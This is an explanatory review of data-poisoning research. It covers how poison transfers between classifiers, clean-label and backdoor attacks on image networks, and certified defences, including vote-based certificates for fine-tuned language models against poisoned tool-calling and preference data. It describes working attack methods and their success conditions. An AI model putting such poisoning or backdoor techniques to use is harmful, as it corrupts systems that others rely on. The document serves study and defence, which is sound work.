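To test the analysis, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each training set had 500 clean images, and the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the enlarged set. The researchers used 1,000 further images to compute the attack and another 1,000 to measure the victim's error, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

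The surrogates were fairly simple models: logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), and support vector machines with straight or curved boundaries. Each had a complex version with weak regularisation and a simple version with strong regularisation. The victims included all of these, plus random forests, ordinary neural networks and a convolutional network. No neural network served as a surrogate, because the authors considered efficient availability attacks on neural networks an open problem at the time.

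Under direct attack, the complex version of each model was more vulnerable than the simple one, as the analysis of gradient size predicts. In the transfer attacks, the best surrogates were generally those that matched the victim's complexity, because their gradients aligned better with the victim's. Simple logistic and ridge surrogates were an exception and seemed to transfer better to linear victims, whatever the victims' complexity. Alignment also correlated with the ratio of the error from transferred poison to the error from a direct attack, which the cosine is supposed to predict.

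Loss variability mattered less. In the same authors' experiments on evasion attacks, surrogates with stable loss surfaces had worked best. For poisoning, higher variability was even associated with better transfer when the surrogate was a support vector machine.

In some cases, poison designed on a surrogate did more damage than poison designed on the victim. This would be impossible under the straight-line formula, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. But a real attack takes many steps over a curved surface and can get stuck, and an attacker using a smoother surrogate can get past places where a direct attack would stall. So full knowledge of the victim is not always an advantage, at least for attackers who follow gradients.

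The second data set held photographs of six well-known people, and the task was to tell the most photographed person from the other five. With 300 training images, the main findings still held, but simple and complex surrogates no longer differed significantly in how well their poison transferred. The authors think this is probably because the training sets were small.

These experiments support the premise that an attacker does not need to know the victim, with some qualifications. The attacker knew which features the victim used and had data from the same source. A budget of 20% is also generous, and transfer worked less well on some of the victims that differed most from the surrogates.

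### The resistance of random forests

Random forests were "quite robust" to the transferred poison, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims have enough capacity to fit odd examples without changing how they classify the rest. Poison designed on simple surrogates looks odd because the attacker has to distort a digit heavily to have much effect on a simple model. A linear classifier has a single boundary, so fitting a distorted 8 moves that boundary for every other image too, whereas a forest can label the distorted digit separately.

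The authors offer this only as a possible reason, and it fits the neural networks better than the forests. Poison from complex surrogates looks much like ordinary digits, so a victim can't isolate it as easily. That would explain why neural networks resisted only poison from simple surrogates, but the authors report no such limit for forests.

The forests were not robust to transferred attacks in general. In the evasion experiments on the same digits, small changes designed on other models fooled them easily. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the answer. If evasion attacks transfer to a model, that is therefore weak evidence that poison does too.

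The forests had also not been tested against poison designed for them, and Demontis and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on random forests at the time. Such an attack is awkward to build because a decision tree is a sequence of questions such as "is this feature above 10?", and training selects each question from a finite list. Changing the training data makes the tree jump from one set of questions to another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

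*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gets around this by changing labels instead of inputs. In the basic version, the attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, records its accuracy, and does the same for every other example, then keeps the most damaging flip and starts again. With 5,000 training examples and 500 flips, this means growing up to 2.5 million trees. But one flipped label seldom changes the questions near the top of a tree, which depend on many examples, so the paper's attack, Timber, usually regrows only a small branch. Timber also works on random forests. It beat earlier methods on damage, speed or both, and two representative defences weakened but did not stop it.

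So random forests are not immune, but Timber is not evidence that attacks transfer, because its attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and can change labels. A company that switched from logistic regression to a random forest might well gain some protection from attackers who don't know about the switch, but it would lose that protection once they found out.

### Surrounding a target image

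Targeted attacks on image networks are a more visual example of transfer. Most of an image network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, which can be pictured as a point in space. The last layer is a linear classifier that divides this space into regions with flat boundaries, one for each class.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label one photograph of a frog as a ship, but can add only clean-label poison, meaning slightly altered pictures of ships that still look like ships and are labeled "ship". An earlier method, feature collision, alters a ship picture until its point in feature space is very close to the frog's. A network that learns to call the poison a ship will then probably call the frog a ship too. But every network has its own feature space, and two points that are close together in one may be far apart in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning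 Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for a looser condition, more likely to hold in a network the attacker had never seen.

Their solution was to surround the frog with several poisons. The poisons' points in feature space form the corners of a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides. If a linear classifier labels every corner "ship", it must label everything inside "ship" as well. For example, suppose the last layer gives each image a score, and a positive score means "ship" rather than "frog". Three poisons have scores of 2, 1 and 3, and the frog's point is a mixture of 50% of the first and 25% of each of the others. A linear score mixes in the same proportions as the points, so the frog's score is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 2$, and the classifier labels it "ship". But if the frog lies outside the polytope, some linear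 classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and still labels the frog correctly.

This theorem applies to a victim only under two conditions. First, the victim must learn to label the poisons as ships, which a network that fits its training data closely will do. Second, the frog must lie inside the polytope in the victim's feature space. The attacker cannot check the second condition. He can only arrange it in the feature spaces of his surrogates and hope that the victim's is similar enough. Earlier work on evasion gave Zhu, Huang and colleagues some grounds for this hope, because it had found that models trained on the same data tend to share directions in which small changes make them misclassify an input.

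Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each victim network had already trained on 48,000 clean images and then retrained only its last layer on another 500. Five of those 500 were poison, which is 1% of the retraining images and about 0.01% of all the images the victim trained on. The attacker had 18 surrogates from six architectures. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates, and the other two had architectures new to the attacker. The researchers report success rates near or above 50% on most victims, across 50 different frog images. Feature collision never exceeded 50% on any victim.

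*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in the polytope attack. Once the frog is just inside the polytope, the attacker has no reason to move it deeper, so it usually ends up near the edge and can easily fall outside in the victim's slightly different feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues instead aimed for the centre by requiring the frog's point to be the plain average of the poisons' points. A variant of this method raised the average success rate by 7.44 percentage points when the victim retrained only its last layer. The gain was 26.75 points when the victim retrained all its layers, which changed the feature space during training.

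To check that centring was responsible, they tried nine uneven mixtures. The attack generally did better the more even the mixture was, especially on unfamiliar architectures. They also tested how much the results depended on the choice of frogs and ships. The average success rate over all 90 pairs of classes was 41%, compared with 47% for frogs and ships.

The assumption of shared structure starts to fail when the surrogates and victims train on different data. In most of these experiments, both had trained on the same 48,000 images. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates on entirely different images from the same collection, the attack's success rate fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped. Similar data can therefore matter as much as similar architecture, and the attacker may not be able to get such data.

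The other result concerns GoogLeNet, whose design differs considerably from that of the surrogates. Both teams found it very hard to poison when victims retrained all their layers. In this setting, Zhu, Huang and colleagues had little success until they surrounded the target in several layers at once. The success rate then rose above 60% on every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates, but the attack still mostly failed on GoogLeNet, whose architecture was not.

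These attacks show that poison designed without access to a victim model can work on it, even if the attacker is unfamiliar with its architecture. But the experiments covered a narrow setting, with small images, networks that are now old, and victims fine-tuned on a few hundred examples. On a common benchmark, the same attacks mostly fail against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch.

### Newer poison for image models

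*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* posed a problem that still has no general solution. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists transfer between models as a topic for future research because many attacks depend on knowing a specific model or architecture. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from work on "unlearnable examples", a kind of availability attack with a defensive purpose. People who don't want companies to train models on their pictures add hard-to-see noise to them, so that a model trained on the pictures performs badly on clean ones. The labels stay correct, but the noise goes into every training image, which makes the poison budget 100%.

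In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed such noise on ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and trained a range of other models on the noisy images. The table gives the models' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where random guessing gives 10%. The older method, from 2021, also used ResNet-18 to design the noise.

| Victim | Clean training data | Older noise (2021) | Newer noise (2026) |
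|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94% | 11% | 10% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95% | 12% | 10% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 91% | 24% | 16% |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 81% | 31% | 11% |
| Three-layer network | 62% | 61% | 14% |
| Two-layer network | 56% | 56% | 18% |

The vision transformer is the most interesting case for the argument because it processes an image as a sequence of patches and has a very different design from ResNet-18. The noise still cut its accuracy from 91% to 16%. The older noise did almost nothing to the shallow networks, and anyone who had tested only that method might have concluded that they were immune. But the newer noise reduced their accuracy to a level not far above guessing.

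Zhu, Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to what a network does to small changes in an image. In a linear classifier, the features are the pixels, so a faint change to the image remains a faint change to the features. A deep network can amplify the change from layer to layer until the features of the noisy image carry little information about those of the clean one. They measured this loss of information for several kinds of noise on ResNet-18, and the loss was generally larger for noise that reduced accuracy more. Their method deliberately makes the features of noisy images in the same class more alike, which leaves less of the variation that a model would need to learn from.

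The experiments leave little doubt that the same poison can harm models with very different architectures when it covers the whole training set. They don't show that an attacker who can poison only 1% of the data could do the same. The effect is also easy to undo. Saving the training images as heavily compressed JPEGs brought accuracy back to about 80% or more for every kind of noise tested, close to the accuracy from training on clean images compressed the same way. This protection comes from treating the data and has little to do with the model's architecture.

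The victim model's starting parameters also matter. Many developers take a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and train it further on their own data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested existing unlearnable examples on such networks. One method had cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 11% in experiments by Zhu, Miao and colleagues. A pretrained ResNet-18, which has the same architecture but different starting parameters, still reached 83% against that method, compared with 84% on clean data.

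To test whether the earlier training was responsible for the network's resistance, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time. The network became less resistant as they replaced more layers. They conclude that a pretrained network already has useful features for recognising objects, so it can connect the real content of an image with its label and relies less on the shortcut in the noise.

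They then designed noise against pretrained surrogates, so that a network trained on the altered pictures would associate each noise pattern with a class strongly enough to override the picture's content. On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced the accuracy of four pretrained convolutional networks to 14–22%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 56–64% on clean data to 21–28%. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, those scores show that the networks still learned a good deal.

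Pretraining protected the networks only until somebody designed poison with pretraining in mind, much as random forests resisted poisoning until Timber. This supports the conclusion that changing the model does not give lasting immunity. It also weakens the premise that the attacker does not need to know the victim. The attacker does not need to know the model's exact architecture, but if he wrongly assumes that it is trained from scratch, his poison may have almost no effect.

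## The case for guarantees within a fixed budget

A certificate covers every possible poison within a stated budget, including poison nobody has thought of yet, so it rules out surprises like the later attacks on random forests and pretrained networks. The guarantee holds whether the attacker designed the poison on the victim model, on a surrogate with another architecture or by trial and error. If no set of 45 altered examples can change a prediction, then a set of 45 designed on a surrogate can't change it either.

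A certificate assumes that the attacker knows the data, the learning algorithm and its random seeds. Transferability helps attackers who know less than this, so it gives this attacker no further advantage. People who make this reply claim only that a learner can be poison-proof within a fixed budget, and the dispute then shifts to how large that budget can be and what must be given up to get the guarantee.

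### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get certificates for neural networks from a vote much like the one behind the $42d\eta$ ceiling. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign every training example to one of $k$ parts by a fixed rule. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part.
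3. To classify an input, run all $k$ models on it and return the class with the most votes. Ties go to whichever class comes first in a fixed order.

The rule in the first step has to assign each example to a part based on that example alone. If the learner put the first 200 examples into one part, the next 200 into another and so on, an attacker could change the contents of every part by inserting a single example at the top of the list. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a part with unchanged contents always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

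Adding or removing one example then changes one part, one model and at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst about that model, namely that a single poisoned example can make it vote however the attacker likes. The most useful thing he can do is to take a vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the prediction survives any

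$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the leading class and 1 if it goes to the runner-up.

Suppose there are 250 models, of which 150 label an image "ship", 60 label it "frog", and the other 40 split their votes among other classes. The gap is 90 votes, so 45 alterations could at worst produce a tie at 105 each. The certificate therefore covers 45 alterations if ties go to "ship" and 44 if they go to "frog". Even if all 250 models agreed, it could cover no more than 125.

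Replacing an example counts as two alterations, a removal and an addition, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. Levine and Feizi count a changed label the same way. A certificate for 44 or 45 alterations therefore covers 22 replacements.

The proof holds for any kind of voting model, so the 250 models could be random forests, convolutional networks or a mixture. Poison that transfers between architectures doesn't help the attacker, because each poisoned example is used to train only one of the models and can harm only that one.

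A defender can use the certificate without knowing whether his data is already poisoned. He trains the models on the data he has and counts their votes. If the certificate covers 45 alterations and the attacker made no more than that, the clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data can make the same mistake.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also extends to backdoor attacks that depend on the poison. The models vote on the image with the trigger included, and the certificate limits how many of those votes the poison can have changed. If the trigger would also fool models trained on clean data, the attacker does not need poison and the certificate does not protect against the attack.

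### How large the certified budgets are

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget for half the test images |
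|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 (0.75%) |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 (0.85%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 (0.018%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 (0.010%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 (0.05%) |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 (0.01%) |

Splitting the training set into more parts allows a larger vote gap between the leading class and the runner-up, but it leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images. A single ResNet-18 trained on the whole set reaches about 94% accuracy. Even the 50-part version is more than 20 points less accurate before any attack, although some of that difference may come from the older network design that Levine and Feizi used.

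The best number of parts depends on the size of the attack the owner fears. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that with 50 parts, 58% of CIFAR-10 test images have a correct answer certified against five alterations, 46% against ten and 19% against 20. With 250 parts, the share is 44% against ten alterations, 34% against 20 and 14% against 50.

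These budgets are small, but so are some transfer attacks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues surrounded an image of a frog with just five altered images of ships. An attacker who inserted five such images into the full CIFAR-10 training set could not change the answer for the 58% of test images certified at that budget, whatever surrogates he had used. Altering five existing images would count as ten changes, and the protected share would be 46%. The models in the original attack were easier to poison because they were retrained on only 500 images. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, poison made up as much as 20% of the training set, far more than any of these certificates covers.

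Training the models takes less computation than it sounds, since each one sees so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about a minute and a half each on one graphics processor. After training, every input still has to go through all the models.

The loss of accuracy nearly disappears if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, or 0.78% of the training set. Each changed label affects only one model, because an image stays in the same part whatever its label. However, the owner has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the images.

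All of these figures assume that the attacker can use his whole budget afresh on each test image. That assumption fits a targeted attack, but an availability attack has to do all its damage with one poisoned data set. If the attacker can change the answer for either of two test images but not for both, neither answer has a certificate, yet accuracy never falls below 50%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, solve an optimisation problem to find the largest number of predictions that one poisoned set can change at once. For a single alteration the difference is slight. In the 50-part CIFAR-10 test, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9% of the answers individually and proved that overall accuracy would stay at or above 68.8%.

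### Letting several models share an example

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, gets larger certificates from the same data. In one version for CIFAR-10, it cuts the training set into 1,600 pieces and trains 1,600 models, each on 32 of the pieces. Each model is still trained on a fiftieth of the data, as it would be if the set were split into 50 separate parts, and each example reaches 32 models, a fiftieth of the total.

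One poisoned example therefore controls the same share of the votes as before, but the attacker has less choice about which votes he controls. With separate parts, he can choose to poison only those whose models vote for the leading class, and switching each of those votes to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Under Finite Aggregation, each poisoned example affects a fixed group of 32 models. If 20 of them vote for the leading class, eight for the runner-up and four for other classes, taking over all 32 narrows the gap by $20 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 44$ votes, compared with 64 if they had all voted for the leading class.

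Wang and colleagues raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten alterations from 46% to 50%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but they had to train 32 times as many models to do it. The largest gain on any data set was 4.8 percentage points, on the traffic signs.

Bagging, a much older method, trains each model on a random sample of the training set, so an example may reach several models or none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also gives certificates, and that these cannot be larger without assumptions about the underlying models. On MNIST they report a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies 92% against 100 insertions, but only 86% against 100 modifications, because each modification counts as both a deletion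 and an insertion.

On CIFAR-10, fixed parts certify more than 46% of the images against 10 alterations and about 34% against 20, while Wang and colleagues report less than 40% and 25% for random sampling (bagging). Bagging certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, because they rest on estimates from a limited number of random samples, and these chances add up for a service that answers millions of queries. Chen and colleagues replace the random sampling with a fixed rule, which limits how many models any one example can affect.

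### Differential privacy

The optimal learner in the agnostic setting takes its method from differential privacy. In the definition that Sosnin and colleagues use, a randomised learner $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(B) \in S] + \delta.$$

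The same inequality, which is meant to keep personal data confidential, also limits poisoning. If $\delta$ is zero, altering $m$ examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Suppose a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ misclassifies a certain email 10% of the time when its data is clean. Ten altered examples can raise that to at most 27%, and 16 to just under 50%, so the right answer is still more likely than the wrong one with up to 16 altered examples. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound reaches 74% after two altered examples.

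Unlike a vote among fixed parts, this guarantee limits how often the learner will go wrong but gives no certainty about any single run. A small $\varepsilon$ also requires a lot of noise, which reduces accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues point out that methods that add the noise to a model's predictions often add more than they need, because they allow for the worst case over all possible data sets.

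### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The certified budgets on CIFAR-10 may be small because the proofs are crude, or because no learner could tolerate much more poisoning. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer accurately, then no learner with a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones.

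For a training set of 50,000 examples and a task that takes 500 clean examples to learn, $N/n$ is 100, or 0.2% of the set. The conjecture does not fix the constant, so the true limit might be several times larger or smaller. Intuitively, if 100 of the 50,000 examples are poison, a random draw of 500 contains one of them on average, so a learner that gathers enough data to learn the task is likely to pick up some poison.

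The formal statement applies to one test input at a time. The learner is accurate on that input if it gives the most likely label with at least some fixed probability, and the attacker succeeds by reducing it to random guessing. The learner should therefore tolerate more poison on some inputs than on others. In MNIST, for instance, a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, which looks more like other digits.

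The paper gives proofs for three kinds of task:

- The learner can already sort the inputs into $k$ groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and poisoning a share of about $1/k$ defeats every learner.
- There are $m$ inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one. This takes on the order of $m$ examples, and the fatal share is about $1/m$.
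- Each of $k$ classes forms a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread. The learner needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ examples, and the fatal share is about $\Delta/k$. Here $\Delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is small when the test point lies almost equally far from the two nearest cloud centres.

The paper also makes a more general argument, similar to the one about the poisoned coin. Suppose two distributions call for different answers but differ by only a small amount $\delta$. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker who alters a share $\delta$ of the data can make one look exactly like the other.

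The general argument gives only a minimum number of examples, and a learner may need far more when labels are noisy. Suppose a learner must distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. The two probabilities differ by 0.02, so the argument gives a minimum on the order of 50 tosses, but the learner needs about 2,500 to name the likelier side 84% of the time. In a record of a million tosses, the conjecture would then allow on the order of 400 poisons, yet an attacker would have to turn about 10,000 heads into tails to overturn a simple majority. The discrepancy grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no choice of constant removes it. Taken literally, the conjecture seems too pessimistic for very noisy tasks, and it is safer to apply it where the labels are mostly reliable.

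Where the conjecture holds, partitioning is close to the best possible defence. If each model needs 500 examples, a training set of 50,000 supports 100 models. If 80 of them vote for the right class and ten for the runner-up, the certificate covers 35 alterations, or 34 if ties go to the runner-up. That is the same order of magnitude as the conjectured limit of 100, so a better way of combining the votes could improve the certificate only by a constant factor. Much larger gains would require models that learn from fewer examples.

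Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by changing only the data augmentation, the random distortions applied to training images to get more use out of them. With better augmentation, CIFAR-10 models reached similar accuracy with half the data, so twice as many could be trained. The certified budget roughly doubled at similar levels of certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the budget more than tripled.

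The conjecture may also exaggerate the danger from availability attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the poison that ruins one test input may differ from the poison that ruins another, and a single poisoned set may be unable to ruin both.

### Certificates for ordinary training

Voting replaces one model with dozens or thousands, but many developers would rather have a guarantee for the single model they already train. The bounds that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang computed in 2017 were an early attempt. They require the test data and the clean training data to come from the same distribution, and Levine and Feizi note that the bounds do not apply to any specific input.

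Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al., 2025) tracks every set of parameters that the permitted poison could produce during training. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 2.00, and poison can make the first update anything from −0.15 to −0.05. After that step, the parameter lies between 1.85 and 1.95. The calculation for the next step has to allow for every value in that interval and every permitted poison. Training ends with a range for each parameter. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer to an input, no permitted poison could have changed that answer.

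The method works with standard training by gradient steps and needs only one model. But the ranges include combinations of parameters that no actual poison could produce, and this slack can build up over many steps. When the method fails to certify an answer, an attack that changes it may or may not exist.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, removed the gap between the damage a certificate allows for and the damage an attack can do. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final predictions as one large optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each example is poisoned. A solver then looks for the most damaging attack. Any solution it finds is an attack that works, and any upper limit it proves on the damage is a valid certificate. The certificate is exact when the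 worst attack found does as much damage as the limit allows.

So far this is feasible only for tiny problems. The models had a single linear layer and at most ten input features, and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With larger budgets, its limits were valid but not exact. Methods such as Abstract Gradient Training certified nothing in these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. Both kinds of certificate apply only to one random seed, with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of examples.

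Faster computers alone may not solve the problem. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who changes labels so that some linear classifier fits all of the altered data and also gives a chosen test point the label he wants. They proved that deciding whether he can do this with fewer than a given number of changes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

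Gupta and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower limits on the minimum number of changes an attacker needs. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small pieces, find the exact minimum for each piece, and add up the results. This limit holds however the victim trains its linear classifier, as long as the classifier fits the altered data. Sometimes the true minimum is very small. In a set of several thousand handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and read a particular 0 as a 4.

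### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models exist, but only for small models and only for the later stages of training. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted voting to text. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token influences the ones after it, so a certificate for the tenth token is of little use if poison can change the third. In their main method, all the models vote on each token before any model moves on to the next.

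Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that no token in the answer can change. Validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output, although he may still change the answer in other ways. Validity is often easier to certify. In the earlier vote of 150 to 60, the attacker needs about 45 alterations to let the runner-up win. If he wants a particular token that no model voted for, he has to move about 75 votes to it from the leading token.

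The researchers' largest experiment tested an assistant that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and used each part to fine-tune a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to make the assistant call a different tool. The highest possible figure with 500 models is about 250, so the models were nearly unanimous on that case. The assistant chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

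Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel could bring the time back down but would require much more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three layers of each model, so that the copies could share the rest of the computation. This made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

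The guarantees were much weaker for conversation. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models, with one to four billion parameters, on a set of human preference judgements split into 20 parts. Developers use such judgements to make models helpful and harmless. With plain voting and one poisoned example, the first token of the answer was guaranteed to stay the same for 86–95% of prompts, and the certified stretch averaged about six tokens. With nine poisoned examples, those figures fell to 10–46% and half a token or less. The certified stretch was longer for specific harmful responses: 20–25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8–9 tokens with nine.

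Voting helped against an actual attack that poisoned far more data than the certified budget allows. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the vote. No theorem guarantees that result, so a better attack might do more damage.

These guarantees do not cover pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained network, so poison in its pretraining data could influence every vote. Ghitu and Wicker describe theirs as the first certified guarantees for language generation, and there seems to be no certificate yet for the pretraining of a large language model. Experimental attacks have succeeded with 250 inserted documents. To certify pretraining against that many by a vote among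 models, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models, each on a separate five-hundredth of the text.

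## The case that transfer is too unreliable to prove much

Critics who rely on certificates accept that poison can transfer between models, but they limit the damage it can do. Other critics doubt that poison transfers reliably enough to support any general conclusion. They point out that attacks often fail after ordinary changes to the victim model's training, and that published poison stays the same while models improve. Both objections concern whether a model can be poison-proof in practice, since neither proves that it would withstand attacks nobody has tried.

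### Four attacks under other conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran four attacks on image classifiers. Feature collision and the polytope attack are targeted attacks. The other two are backdoors, which make a network misclassify any image with a small patch on it. The clean-label backdoor distorts a training image so that its real content is harder to learn from, then adds the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor distorts an ordinary image until its features match those of a patched one, so the patch never appears in the training data.

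The researchers first rebuilt each attack's original test as closely as they could, but picked the target image and the network at random in each of 100 trials. Then they changed one condition at a time. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Condition | Feature collision | Polytope attack | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
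| Standard training | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller distortions | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Standard training here means stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for such networks, plus random flips and crops of the training images. The original tests of feature collision and the polytope attack used neither. (For the polytope attack, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%.)

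Three of the attacks were meant for victims who fine-tune a pretrained network, but the original tests drew the pretraining and fine-tuning images from the same dataset. With networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor did much worse, while the polytope attack succeeded every time. So more realistic tests do not always make attacks less successful.

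The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at 86% against an unknown architecture only because its original test already used different architectures for the surrogate and the victim. Both were ResNets, so the attack was transferring between similar architectures.

The targeted attacks also depended on the exact target picture. Flipping it left to right cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and of the polytope attack to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera system to misread his own car can't know exactly what picture the camera will take.

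### What "1%" and "clean-label" can hide

With the poisoned share fixed at 1%, changing the size of the training set could reverse the ranking of the attacks. The polytope attack succeeded every time with five poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same range.

The share of data poisoned is also a poor measure of how hard the poison is to place. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and recorded where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 of them, depending on the class. In a collection with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would hold only 0.01% of the data, a hundredth of the 1% budget used in many experiments.

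Some "clean-label" poisons were visibly damaged because the attacks set loose limits on distortion, or none at all. Feature collision penalised large changes but did not cap them, and in the rebuilt test each poison began with a faint copy of the target image over it. The polytope attack could shift every colour value by up to 10% of its range, which left one picture of an aeroplane covered in noise. When changes were limited to about 3%, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%. Much of its success had depended on changes that a human checker could see, although that matters less where nobody looks at the images.

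### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same rules, with random targets and the 3% limit on distortion. In the fine-tuning test, the victim had 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker designed the poison on a ResNet-18, and the researchers tried it on that network and on two architectures the attacker had not seen. In the other test, the victim trained from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and the researchers averaged the results over three architectures.

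| Attack | Fine-tuning, known victim | Fine-tuning, unknown victims | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Polytope attack | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
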